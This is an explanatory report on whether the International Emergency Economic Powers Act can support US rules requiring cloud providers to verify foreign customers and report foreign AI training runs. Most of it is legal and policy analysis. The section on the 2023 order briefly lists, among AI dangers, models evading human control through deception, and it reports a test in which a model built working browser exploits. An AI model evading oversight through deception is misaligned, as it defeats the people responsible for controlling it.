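# Emergency economic powers as the legal basis for cloud know-your-customer rules in the United States

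## Cloud computing, customer checks and emergency economic powers

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules for cloud computing would require companies that rent out computing power to verify who their customers are. American banks have followed such rules for decades. Since January 2021, the US government has tried to apply them to cloud companies' foreign customers, at first to make it harder for hackers abroad to use American servers. In October 2023 it added a second aim, to learn when foreign customers use those servers to train large artificial intelligence (AI) models. The legal basis is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 statute that lets the president control transactions involving foreign property interests after declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat. Whether IEEPA can lawfully support customer checks, and whether it suits lasting oversight, depends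 on what cloud companies sell and how the statute works.

### What a cloud provider rents out

A cloud provider fills data centers with computers and lets customers use them over the internet for a fee. Some customers pay for a finished program, such as online accounting software, and can do little with it beyond what its makers intended. With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), a more basic product, customers rent computing, storage or networking and use it to run software of their own choosing. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (2011), written by Mell and Grance for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, provides the usual technical definition. Under its IaaS passage, which the records-research project InterPARES Trust reproduces, the customer can run "arbitrary software", including operating systems, but does not manage the underlying infrastructure.

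The first of the cloud orders, the White House's *Taking Additional Steps to Address the National Emergency* of January 2021, uses nearly the same test. A product counts as IaaS if the customer can run software on it "that is not predefined". In *A Final Trump EO Would Regulate Cloud Software and Remote Computing Services*, the law firm Wiley called the definition potentially sweeping because it covers free trials and both "managed" services, where the provider handles some of the configuration or maintenance, and "unmanaged" ones, where the provider only keeps the product available. The definition also covers virtualized services. Baker McKenzie's *US Government Issues Executive Order* explains that these split one physical machine into several virtual computers that customers reach over the internet, so unrelated customers can share the same hardware.

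Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) is useful because customers can run any software on it, but this also makes misuse hard to detect. A rented server can host a shop's website, train a language model or send out stolen data. The provider can measure processor hours and network traffic, which give some indication of what the customer is doing, but it did not choose the software and ordinarily has no reason to inspect it.

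Resellers stand between cloud providers and the people who use their servers. A reseller holds an account with a provider and sells the service on, often with technical support or billing in a local currency. The January 2021 order, as hosted by the legal publisher Justia, defines a "Reseller Account" as one that supplies IaaS to a person who will then offer it "in whole or in part, to a third party". The provider's customer is then the reseller, so any record of who uses the server would be in the reseller's files. The reseller's buyer may in turn have sublet the capacity to someone else.

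Even without a reseller, a provider may know little more about a customer than an email address and a means of payment. Customers can often buy cloud computing through a web form in minutes, without dealing with an employee. The provider needs a way to contact them and a way to charge them, and neither requires proof of identity. Providers know more about large corporate clients, who negotiate contracts and may undergo credit checks. US sanctions law already forbids dealings with certain listed people, so providers have reason to check customers' names against the lists, but a false name will usually pass.

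The government was unsure how much information cloud providers held about their customers. In *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), published in September 2021, the U.S. Department of Commerce asked the industry whether providers collected information on the "true users" of their products, including those who came through resellers, and how they detected fake names and fraudulent identity documents. The department said that foreign attackers obtain accounts, use them against American targets, destroy the evidence and move to another service. If a provider had accurately recorded who opened an account, that record would remain after the attacker moved on.

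### Know-your-customer checks in banking

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a business to establish who its customer really is before or while serving it. The cloud proposals are modeled on banking rules, in particular two sections of the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed in October 2001 after the September 11 attacks.

Section 326 directs the Treasury secretary to set minimum standards for identifying people who open accounts at financial institutions. The Treasury and the banking regulators then wrote a rule that has required each bank to have a written customer identification program since October 2003. Before opening an account, the bank must obtain the customer's name, address and an identification number, plus a date of birth if the customer is an individual. The number is normally a taxpayer number for an American, while a foreigner can give a passport number and the country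 that issued it. The bank then has a reasonable time to verify enough of this information to form a reasonable belief that it knows the customer's true identity. It may use documents, such as a passport, or other sources, such as a credit bureau. The program must also set out what the bank will do when verification fails, including when it will refuse or close the account. The bank must keep the identifying details for five years after the account closes.

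Section 311 lets the Treasury secretary designate a foreign jurisdiction, a foreign financial institution, a class of transactions or a type of account as being of "primary money laundering concern" if the secretary finds reasonable grounds for doing so. The secretary can then order American institutions to take one or more of five "special measures". Four of them involve keeping records, filing reports and finding out who is behind particular accounts. The fifth, which is much harsher, lets the secretary forbid correspondent accounts or attach conditions to them, but only by regulation. A correspondent account is one that an American bank keeps for a foreign bank so that the foreign bank's customers can move dollars. The American bank does not know those customers, and a cloud provider is in roughly the same position with a reseller's clients.

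Both sections are permanent law and require no declared emergency or renewal. In section 326, Congress itself set out the duty to verify identity and keep the records. The cloud orders adopt the checks, the special measures and some of the vocabulary, but rely on IEEPA for their legal authority.

The bank rule also has a practical advantage because it applies to every new customer, American or foreign. If a rule covers only foreign customers, the seller must first determine who is foreign, and a customer who wants to avoid the checks can falsely claim to live in the United States. The Commerce Department raised this problem in 2021, when it asked whether checks on foreign customers would "in practice necessitate" checks on all customers.

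### How IEEPA works

IEEPA came out of an attempt to narrow presidential power. Until 1977 presidents used the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 in peacetime emergencies as well as in war, and the emergencies tended not to end. In the early 1970s the Senate set up a committee to study the only emergency known to be in force, which President Truman had declared in 1950. The committee found four in force, according to *National Emergencies Act* (2025), a report by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to govern how emergencies begin and end. The following year it confined the 1917 act's emergency powers to wartime and put the peacetime versions into IEEPA.

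The statute is codified in the United States Code under the heading *International Emergency Economic Powers*. Under section 1701, the president may use its powers only to deal with an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country's economy, foreign policy or national security. The threat must come wholly or in substantial part from abroad, and the president must declare a national emergency over it. A new threat requires a new declaration. The cloud orders build on an emergency over malicious cyber activity that President Obama declared in April 2015.

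The statute does not define "unusual and extraordinary", and in practice the president decides what qualifies. Unlike several trade statutes, IEEPA does not require any agency to investigate or make findings before the president acts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for the President to Impose Tariffs* (2025). Courts have been reluctant to second-guess the declaration of an emergency but more willing to review what a president does under it. In *Yoshida*, a 1975 case about a Nixon-era import surcharge under the 1917 act, the appeals court held that the measure must be reasonably related to the emergency. The president must also consult Congress "in every possible instance" before using the powers, report to it immediately on using them, and report again at least every six months.

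Section 1702(a)(1)(B) contains the main grant of power. The president may investigate, regulate, direct, compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit a long list of dealings in property, from acquiring, holding and using it to transferring, importing and exporting it, and finally "transactions involving" it. The president may also block property while an investigation is pending. Congress added the blocking power in 2001 in the USA PATRIOT Act, which also produced the bank rules, according to the notes to the United States Code's *Presidential authorities*. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), which held that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs, the majority read each of the section's nine verbs as a distinct kind of action against foreign actors or against Americans engaged in foreign commerce. Neighboring clauses cover foreign exchange, bank transfers and,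 in time of armed hostilities or attack, confiscation.

The Iran hostage crisis of 1979 to 1981 was the first large test of this language. President Carter blocked the Iranian government's assets in the United States. Under the settlement that freed the hostages, he nullified the court attachments that American creditors had obtained against those assets and ordered the banks holding the assets to transfer them. The Supreme Court upheld both steps as exercises of IEEPA in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). The settlement also suspended Americans' legal claims against Iran. The justices found no authority for the suspension in the statute's text but upheld it anyway. According to the Congressional Research Service, they relied on the "tenor" of IEEPA and on Congress's long acceptance of presidents settling claims with foreign governments.

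The government can use section 1702(a)(1)(B) only if a foreign country or one of its nationals has "any interest" in the property concerned. The person or the property must also be subject to US jurisdiction. The person who receives the order can be American. For example, a freeze on a foreign official's money is in practice an order to the New York bank that holds it. The statute does not define property or set a minimum size for the interest. The Treasury's sanctions regulations supply very wide definitions, which include contracts and services "of any nature whatsoever".

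Section 1702(a)(2) also lets the president demand information, which is important for a scheme that consists largely of record-keeping. He may require "any person" to keep full records and furnish complete information under oath, in reports or otherwise. This information can concern a transaction covered by section 1702(a)(1), before, during or after its completion, or property in which a foreign national has or had an interest. The president can also require whatever other information is necessary to enforce his other powers under the section. Where he could require a report, he can also require the underlying papers, including contracts, letters and account books. The text does not limit these duties to people suspected of wrongdoing.

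Section 1702(b) takes some matters out of the president's reach. He may not use IEEPA to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly":

- personal communications, by post, telephone or otherwise, that do not involve a transfer of anything of value;
- donations of articles such as food, clothing and medicine to relieve human suffering, unless he determines that they would seriously impair his ability to deal with the emergency, respond to coercion, or endanger US forces in or near hostilities;
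- the import or export of information and informational materials, such as publications, films, photographs and news feeds;
- transactions ordinarily incident to travel.

Congress added the exception for informational materials in 1988 and rewrote it in 1994, when it also added the travel exception. The 1988 wording covered publications, films, phonograph records and "other informational materials". The 1994 wording applies "regardless of format or medium of transmission", though its examples of digital media go no further than CD-ROMs. The exception does not protect exports that were subject to certain export controls (the sections it cites have since been repealed) or acts that the espionage laws prohibit.

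A company that obeys an IEEPA order is released from any obligation it would otherwise have owed, and it cannot be held liable for acts done in good faith under the statute. For example, a bank that freezes an account on the president's instructions is protected if the depositor sues.

Section 1705 makes it unlawful to violate any license, order, regulation or prohibition issued under IEEPA, or to attempt, conspire to commit or cause a violation. The civil penalty can reach $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, even if the violation was not willful. Inflation adjustments have raised the fixed figure, which has been $377,700 since January 15, 2025, according to OFAC (2025), the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, which administers most US sanctions. Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* reports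 that the figure did not rise in 2026 because a government shutdown had prevented publication of the October 2025 price index used in the calculation. The fixed figure matters more to a business that sells cheap services in bulk, since twice the price of a fifty-dollar server rental is only $100. Willful violations are crimes, with fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

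Presidents usually begin with an executive order, a signed instruction to the officials under them. An order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) can also bind the public directly, as an asset freeze does. A regulation is a detailed rule that an agency issues under legal authority and that binds companies and individuals. In the usual procedure, called notice and comment, the agency publishes a nonbinding draft, accepts written comments from anyone, and responds to the significant ones when it issues the final rule.

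### Renewing and ending an emergency

Under the *National Emergencies Act* (1976), a president who declares an emergency must immediately send the proclamation to Congress, publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and specify which statutory powers he means to use. The emergency lapses on its anniversary unless, during the 90 days before that date, the president publishes a continuation notice and sends it to Congress. The act does not require new findings or a vote for a renewal, and it does not limit the number of renewals. The notes to the United States Code list a continuation notice for the Zimbabwe emergency, declared in March 2003, in every year from 2004 to 2022.

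Under the National Emergencies Act, each chamber of Congress "shall meet to consider a vote" on ending an emergency within six months of its declaration and every six months while it lasts. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee did so twice in 1980, over Iran. After that, the Congressional Research Service found no public record of Congress or its committees discussing the end of an ongoing emergency until 2005, when a House member introduced a resolution about Hurricane Katrina. In practice, both chambers treat the six-month review as optional, something they may take up when a member introduces a resolution.

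A president can end an emergency by proclamation, and Congress can end one by joint resolution. The 1976 act originally let the two chambers end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president for signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court held legislative vetoes of that type unconstitutional, and Congress then amended the act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding the veto requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

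The act speeds up such resolutions by limiting them to 15 days in committee and requiring a floor vote within three days after that. A House majority can keep these deadlines from running out. In March 2025 the House adopted a rule that the remaining days of its session would not count as calendar days for resolutions against emergencies that President Trump had declared on February 1.

The veto has been the larger obstacle. In 2019 both chambers voted twice to end President Trump's emergency over the southern border, and he vetoed both resolutions. The House voted 248 to 181 to override the first veto, short of the 286 votes needed, and the Senate voted 53 to 36 to override the second, short of the 60 needed. Emergencies that rest on IEEPA have drawn less opposition. Members of Congress first tried to end any of them in 2023, with five House resolutions on Congo, Libya, Iraq, Yemen and Syria,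 and none got more than 30 votes.

The tariff disputes of 2025 and 2026 brought out more opponents. On February 11, 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives voted 219 to 211, with six Republicans in favor, to pass *H. J. Res. 72* (2026), a one-sentence resolution to end the emergency behind the tariffs on Canada. *The House Votes to Rein in Trump’s Canada Tariffs*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, nonetheless treated the vote as an example of Congress's weakness. It put the chances of overriding the expected veto "between zero and nil" and noted that 205 Republicans had stood with the president despite widespread private doubts about the tariffs.

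By February 2025, members of Congress had introduced 16 resolutions to end an emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service. The only one to become law ended the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023. The House had passed it by 229 votes to 197, well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, and it took effect because President Biden signed it.

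## The January 2021 order on foreign users of American cloud servers

On January 19, 2021, his last full day in office, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the U.S. Department of Commerce to propose rules requiring cloud providers to check their customers' identities. According to its preamble, foreign hackers who use American servers move on before investigators can get information "through legal process", such as subpoenas and warrants. American providers must comply with these demands, but their records are of little use if the customer gave a false name and has already left. The preamble also says that hackers use foreign resellers to gain access and avoid detection.

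O'Brien (2021), the national security adviser, went further in a statement the same day, writing that abuse of American cloud services had "played a role in every cyber incident during the last four years". He named the break-ins at the security firm FireEye and the software maker SolarWinds but gave no evidence for the rest, and his claim about every incident is hard to believe. Microsoft's *New nation-state cyberattacks* (2021) provided better support six weeks later. It disclosed that Hafnium, a hacking group based in China, was stealing data through previously unknown flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email servers and worked mainly from virtual private servers leased in the United States. Fortune (2021) reported that the American servers helped the group avoid detection.

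### A break-in run through Arizona and Illinois

A Russian operation from 2016 shows in more detail how hackers use rented American machines. In July 2018 a grand jury indicted twelve officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over hacking aimed at the 2016 presidential election (*United States of America v. Viktor Borisovich Netyksho*, U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2018).

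According to the indictment, the officers entered the network of the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee on April 12, 2016, with a password they had tricked an employee into typing. They installed a program called X-Agent on at least ten computers. It recorded keystrokes, took screenshots and sent the results to a server that the GRU had leased in Arizona, where the officers logged in to read them. About a week later they set up a computer overseas to relay the traffic, which hid the link between the infected machines and the Arizona server. They also used the campaign committee's network to get into the Democratic National Committee's, where they compressed gigabytes of files and moved them to a second leased computer, in Illinois. On June 20 they deleted the Arizona server's logs, including its login history.

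The officers used false identities and paid for their servers in cryptocurrency. If a rule had made the Arizona provider ask for a passport, an intelligence agency could presumably have supplied a fake one. Payment and email records might have been more useful, since they link parts of the operation in the indictment. One cryptocurrency account funded both a virtual private server and the web address where the officers later published stolen emails. The officers had also used the email account behind that server to register the link-shortening account they used to deceive the Clinton campaign's chairman. The 2021 order would make providers keep such details, though investigators in this case evidently found them without such a rule.

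### The 2015 cyber emergency

Trump relied on an emergency that President Obama had declared under IEEPA on April 1, 2015, in Executive Order 13694, which has the title *Blocking the Property of Certain Persons Engaging in Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2015). Obama had found that malicious cyber activity from abroad had become so common and severe that it met IEEPA's test of an unusual and extraordinary threat. Trump found that "additional steps must be taken" to deal with that emergency and did not declare a new one.

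Obama's order was a sanctions measure. It froze the American property of anyone whom the Treasury secretary, after consulting the attorney general and the secretary of state, found responsible for foreign cyber activity that was reasonably likely to cause a significant threat to the country's security, foreign policy or economy. The activity also had to have one of four purposes or effects:

- harming computers that support critical infrastructure;
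- significantly compromising the services that critical infrastructure provides;
- significantly disrupting the availability of a computer or network;
- stealing significant amounts of money, trade secrets or personal information for gain.

The Treasury could also freeze the property of foreign companies that knowingly used stolen trade secrets, and of anyone who materially supported the hackers with goods or services. Foreigners who met the criteria could not enter the United States. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015) called this a "new, targeted authority" for the most significant threats.

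Obama widened the order on December 28, 2016, seven weeks after the election. The amended text (Federal Register, 2017) added a fifth kind of harm, tampering with or stealing information to interfere with elections. It also froze the property of people listed in an annex, without requiring a separate Treasury decision on each. The next amendment was Trump's cloud order. It changed the 2015 text only by adding the commerce secretary to the officials the Treasury consults on reports to Congress.

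Because Trump used an existing emergency, he did not have to find that rented servers were themselves an unusual and extraordinary threat. He still had to notify Congress, and the White House released his letter that evening, according to Route Fifty's *Trump’s last-day order clamps down on foreign access to US-based IaaS* (2021). But IEEPA requires a new declaration for a new threat, so any cloud rule has to respond to the threat that Obama described, which is easy to argue for a rule aimed at hackers working from rented servers.

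Unlike the 2015 order, which let the Treasury act against people it had linked to an attack, the 2021 order would require American companies to check all their foreign customers, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong. The rules would also depend on a president renewing the emergency every year. President Biden first renewed it on March 29, 2021, in a notice that Visual Compliance (2021), a trade-compliance service, lists among that month's presidential documents.

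### What the order told Commerce to propose

Cloud providers have no obligations under the 2021 order until the Commerce Department issues final rules. Section 1 gave the commerce secretary 180 days, until July 18, 2021, to propose verification rules for public comment, and section 7 delegated the president's IEEPA powers to the secretary for that purpose. The order sets no deadline for finishing the rules.

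Under section 1, the rules must set minimum standards for verifying a foreign person who opens or maintains an account, including the documents that a lessee or sub-lessee must produce. Providers would have to keep records of:

- the customer's name, national identification number and address;
- the means and source of payment, including card numbers and cryptocurrency wallet addresses;
- an email address and telephone number;
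- the internet addresses from which the customer used or administered the account, with the date and time of each occasion.

The last item is in effect a running log of the customer's visits, which goes well beyond what a bank must collect when it opens an account. Its stated purpose is to keep verifying who owns the account. In *A Final Trump EO Would Regulate Cloud Software and Remote Computing Services*, the law firm Wiley warned that the record-keeping duties could become the internet equivalent of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, which requires communications companies to be able to carry out wiretaps. The comparison is a little strong, since a log of connections does not contain what the customer wrote or stored, but both measures would have private companies build their systems partly around investigators' needs.

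Under Section 1, the secretary may also exempt a provider, a type of account or a type of lessee after consulting the secretaries of defense and homeland security, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence. One possible ground is that the provider follows security best practices that deter abuse in other ways. A large company with a good fraud team might therefore avoid the identity checks altogether.

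Section 2 covers two "special measures", a term from the bank rules. Both let the secretary forbid accounts or attach conditions to them. One applies to people in a foreign jurisdiction if the secretary has reasonable grounds to conclude that "any significant number" of people there either sell American cloud services that hackers use or obtain them directly for hacking. The order does not define a significant number. Relevant factors include how much malicious activity comes from the place and whether it has a mutual legal assistance treaty with the United States, under which the two governments help each other gather evidence.

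The other measure applies to particular foreign persons and requires reasonable grounds to conclude that a person has established a pattern of selling services that hackers use, or of obtaining them for hacking. For this measure, the secretary must consider how much of the person's business is legitimate and whether a milder step would be enough.

The drafting of the jurisdiction measure is inconsistent. The secretary can make the necessary finding about a country whose hackers buy directly from American providers, but the clause describing the measure mentions only jurisdictions with people "offering" the services, meaning resellers. Read literally, that clause would not let the secretary impose a countrywide measure based on a finding about direct buyers.

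Before choosing either measure under section 2, the secretary must weigh the competitive harm to American providers, the effect on legitimate business, and the consequences for national security, law enforcement and foreign policy. Neither measure can take effect until 180 days after Commerce issues final verification rules.

Section 5 defines a US provider as any "United States person" that offers infrastructure as a service. That term covers citizens, permanent residents, companies organized under American law and their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. A French engineer who rents a server while visiting Chicago is therefore not a foreign person under the order, but becomes one after returning to Lyon.

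The definition of "malicious cyber-enabled activities" matters more for the legal question. It covers any activity not authorized by US law that seeks to compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computers, networks or the information on them. Unlike the 2015 order, it has no threshold of seriousness, so defacing a school's website would qualify. A provider could argue that rules based on this definition go beyond the emergency, which concerns *significant* attacks. The government could reply that nobody can tell how serious a customer's crimes will be when the customer signs up.

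### From the order to the advance notice

On January 20, the Biden administration paused pending regulatory actions so that its own officials could review them. Wiley's lawyers wrote the next day that they could not tell whether it would keep Trump's order or carry it out. Biden kept it. When he issued his own cybersecurity order shortly before leaving office four years later, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy cited Trump's as a precedent for a last-minute order that the next president chose not to revoke.

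Commerce missed the July deadline. It sent a document to the White House for review on August 6 and got clearance on September 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2021), a blog that follows security regulation. The document, published on September 24, was an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, in which an agency asks questions before it drafts a rule. It contained no rule text, so it did not meet the order's requirement to propose regulations. Commerce did not propose them until January 2024, two and a half years late.

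The notice had 15 numbered questions, many with several parts. The U.S. Department of Commerce asked whether to combine a short list of compulsory checks with a "risk-based" program that each provider would design for its own business. It asked whether to enforce the rules through regular audits, through reports of suspicious activity, or only after someone had traced an attack to a provider. On exemptions, it asked whether they should expire and whether providers could assess their own compliance. It also asked how a provider could establish which country a customer was in. A measure against a whole jurisdiction would be hard to apply without that information.

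Commerce acknowledged that foreign hackers can often get fake names and government documents, and asked whether the rules should therefore emphasize continuing checks more than checks when an account is opened.

### Where the commenters split

The notice had drawn 21 comments by the time the U.S. Department of Commerce drafted its rule. In its 2024 summary, the department reported that many commenters wanted it to interpret "provider" broadly, to catch as much malicious activity as possible. Others wanted a narrow interpretation that would exclude companies selling only finished programs or tools for building them.

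The Motion Picture Association, which represents Hollywood studios, wanted broad rules, mainly because of film piracy. TorrentFreak's *MPA Wants Cryptocurrency Exchanges To Help Identify Online Pirates* reports that the association asked for the rules to cover web hosts, domain registrars, payment processors, advertising networks and cryptocurrency exchanges, among others. It also wanted checks on American customers and financial penalties for providers that failed to comply. Running a pirate film site need not compromise anyone's computer, so it does not obviously fit the order's definition of malicious activity, let alone a national security emergency. The comment is an early sign that people would find many other uses for a large store of verified identities.

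Commenters disagreed less about foreign subsidiaries, the separately incorporated companies that American providers own abroad. Those who addressed the point argued that "United States person" should not include subsidiaries, because including them would go beyond the order. The order's text supports this reading, since it mentions foreign branches but not subsidiaries. But excluding subsidiaries could make it easy for a foreign customer to avoid the checks while still buying from an American group.

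The sharpest dispute was over whether attackers could evade the checks. In the Inside Cybersecurity article *Cloud Service Providers Argue for 'Risk-Based Approach' To Prevent Abuse*, Friedman (2021) reported that Microsoft and Google Cloud had asked Commerce to back away from the plan, arguing that their existing safeguards already met the government's aims. BSA, the software industry's trade group, argued that hackers skilled enough to attack from American clouds could also get around the data collection. *Comments to the U.S. Commerce Department on Deterring Malicious Cyber-Enabled Threats* (2021), from the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), listed stolen payment details, shell companies, and verified accounts bought on the black market as ways to do so. ITIF also told Commerce that checking foreign customers would mean checking Americans too.

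In the film studios' experience, too, pirates almost always lied about who they were, but the studios concluded that the checks had to be strict enough to expose the lies. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Comments on the Advanced Notice Of Proposed Rulemaking* took a middle position. It argued that some regulation is justified because providers do not bear all the harm to society from the anonymous accounts they sell. It favored a minimal initial check, repeated later, that would give investigators what they need "in most, but not all, cases".

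That standard is reasonable for ordinary crime, because a convincing false identity takes more money and effort than many offenders will put in. It is less reassuring for groups like the GRU. The attacks that best fit a national emergency tend to come from the people most able to defeat an identity check, and the case for the rules is weakest for those attacks unless the payment and connection records prove useful in themselves. ITIF suggested that government and industry study whether the proposed measures would work, so that Commerce would have more evidence for later proposals.

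Business groups also worried about Europe. In July 2020 the European Union's highest court had struck down Privacy Shield, an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States, and the two sides were negotiating a replacement. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021) warned that collecting foreigners' identity numbers could raise the same concerns, and that European governments were already favoring policies likely to shut out American cloud companies. It supported the order's goal but asked Biden to rescind the order. So did ITIF, which preferred the voluntary information-sharing between companies and government that section 3 of the order encourages. ITIF added that Commerce could already use export controls to restrict cloud exports to particular foreign businesses.

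In 2021 the argument was about whether the rules would work and what they would cost. Neither letter questioned whether IEEPA allowed the president to require the checks, and Commerce's summary of the 21 comments mentions no such objection.

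## The October 2023 order and the extension to AI model training

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave much of the federal government instructions on artificial intelligence. Two of its subsections extended the cloud customer checks that President Trump had ordered in 2021. Under 4.2(c), the Commerce Department would learn when foreigners used American servers to train large AI models. Under 4.2(d), foreign resellers would have to verify their own customers. The AI provisions in Commerce's proposed rule come from this order, although it is no longer in force (AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*).

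Developers train a model by running enormous amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its answers. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 specialized chips for 90 to 100 days, according to leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. A foreign developer without that much hardware has good reason to rent it from an American company. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the US share of the world's AI computing power installed since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%.

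The U.S. Department of Commerce later explained in its proposed rule that foreign hackers could use rented computing power to train models that assist or automate their attacks. The government therefore wanted to know who was behind certain training runs.

### Training reports and resellers' customers

Section 4.2(c) of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) gave Commerce 90 days to propose the reporting rule. An American provider would have to report when a foreign person dealt with it to train a large model with "potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity", but the customer would not need permission to train. The report would give at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run, and Commerce could ask for more.

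Commerce has little direct power over foreign resellers, so the order worked through American providers. A provider would have to bar a foreign reseller from selling its services unless the reseller reported every such training run by a foreign customer to the provider, which would then pass the reports to Commerce.

Subsection 4.2(d) was broader because it covered every foreign person with an account at a foreign reseller, whether or not that person trained an AI model. Commerce had 180 days to propose minimum standards for verifying these customers' identities. The list of required records, which included payment details and a dated log of IP addresses, was nearly the same as in the 2021 order but omitted the national identification number. Commerce could exempt individual resellers, such as those that followed good security practices.

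The resellers would keep these records themselves, so an investigator might still have to get a customer's details from a company abroad, which was one of the problems that had prompted the 2021 order. Subsection 4.2(e) partly addressed this by letting Commerce require resellers to send verifications to their American providers.

### Two statutes in one section

Section 4.2 also required reports from companies that develop powerful models, and Biden based this requirement on a different statute, the Defense Production Act. The Act dates from 1950, when President Truman wanted to direct private industry toward the needs of the Korean War. It gives the president powers over defense supply, including a power to collect information, without requiring a declared emergency.

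| | Section 4.2(a) | Section 4.2(c) and (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Defense Production Act | IEEPA and the 2015 cyber emergency |
| Who reports | Developers of powerful models and owners of very large computing clusters | American cloud providers, with information from foreign resellers |
| Whose activity | Their own | Foreign customers' |
| Main contents | Training plans, security measures, control of model weights, safety test results, and the location and size of clusters | At least the customer's identity and the existence of a training run; resellers also keep identity records |
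| Dangers in view | Weapons, cyberattacks and evasion of human control, among others | Malicious cyber activity |

Neither statute alone would have supported the whole section well. IEEPA requires a foreign interest in property, and there is ordinarily none when an American company trains its own model in its own data center. The Defense Production Act has no such requirement, but it is a poor fit for foreign cloud customers because it concerns American industry's ability to supply the country's defense. A foreign start-up that rents servers in Ohio is a customer of that industry rather than part of it.

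Besides providing information about foreign customers, providers would also have to impose identity checks and cut off resellers that failed to report. The Defense Production Act's information power does not clearly authorize those requirements, whereas IEEPA lets the president regulate or prohibit transactions. Biden also had a practical reason to use IEEPA, since the 2021 order already provided an emergency and a set of definitions.

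President Biden separated the two legal bases when he notified Congress. In his letter, in the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he invoked the cyber emergency only for sections 4.2(c) and (d) and for the powers that section 4.2(e) delegated to carry them out.

### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, argues that requiring reports from developers exceeded the authority granted by the Defense Production Act. Presidents have used the act mainly to secure physical supplies, from Korean War materials to ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Mehra interprets its power to collect information as serving that purpose. She writes that AI was not in short supply and that the reports seemed designed to inform future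 regulation. She adds that courts might apply the major questions doctrine, under which they expect Congress to be clear when it delegates a power of great economic or political importance.

The government has a decent reply in the act's text. The passage that Mehra quotes lets the president collect information to enforce the act and to conduct "industry studies" of whether American industry can support the national defense. The act's definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure, which can be "cyber-based". A survey of who is building the most powerful models, and how well they protect those models from theft, looks a lot like an industry study.

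Mehra's evidence about the order's purpose is also weaker than it first appears. The passages she quotes on fraud, bias and the labeling of AI-generated content come from the order's opening statements of policy, while section 4.2(a) itself refers to the national defense and critical infrastructure. The reply is less convincing for the requirements to report safety test results and to keep reporting "on an ongoing basis", which resemble supervision more than a study.

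Mehra thinks a revised order under the Defense Production Act would be legally safer if it were framed around foreign threats, because courts give presidents more room in foreign affairs and national security. Her reasoning would also support section 4.2(c), provided that the section addresses the foreign threat the president has declared.

### From hacking to model training

Biden relied on the 2015 cyber emergency rather than declaring a new one over AI. He found that "additional steps" were necessary to deal with that emergency, specifically foreign hackers' use of American cloud services. In his letter to Congress, he linked this to AI by referring to "developments in associated technologies".

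IEEPA's requirement of a foreign property interest is fairly easy to meet here, because a foreign customer has an interest in its cloud contract. The connection to the emergency is more doubtful, because a training run can contribute to a significant cyberattack only if the model turns out to be good at hacking and somebody uses it for that purpose. The developer named in the report may have had nothing to do with the attack.

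The emergency's sanctions, by contrast, target people linked to malicious activity. When Biden updated the sanctions criteria in January 2025, his letter (*House Document 119-13*) cited ransomware and intrusions into critical infrastructure among the growing threats. A training report would cover a foreign university even if it had no link to such activity.

Still, the government can make a reasonable case. IEEPA's information power is not limited to suspects, and a report is a light burden compared with an asset freeze. The danger is also less speculative than it was in 2023. Bogaart and colleagues reported on a controlled test by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, in which the Chinese model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model derived the attacks from security fixes that had not yet reached users.

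Training reports would not cover a hacker who rents a server to run an existing model. Anyone can download an open-weight model such as GLM 5.3 and run it without training anything, so the provider would have no training run to report. The identity checks in the 2021 order would cover that hacker, and those checks are more closely connected to the emergency.

The argument from possible future use also has no obvious limit. A foreign student could one day use a computer science degree for hacking, but few people would accept that as grounds for requiring universities to report their foreign students under IEEPA. The government would need to show that large models pose a distinctive cyber risk and that its rule identifies the models that pose it. If its concern were foreign progress in AI generally, IEEPA would require a new declaration for that new threat.

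### Risks outside the cyber emergency

The order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model" covered much more than hacking. It meant a large, general-purpose model that performed well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Of the order's examples, only cyberattacks fit naturally within the 2015 emergency. The others included helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons and evading human control through deception.

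The difference is clearest for biological models. For developers' reports, the order's interim threshold was 10^26 computing operations for most models, but only 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. Subsection 4.2(c), which covered cloud providers, had no lower threshold for biological models. If a foreign laboratory used 10^24 operations on rented American chips to train a model of viral genomes, its provider would not have to report it.

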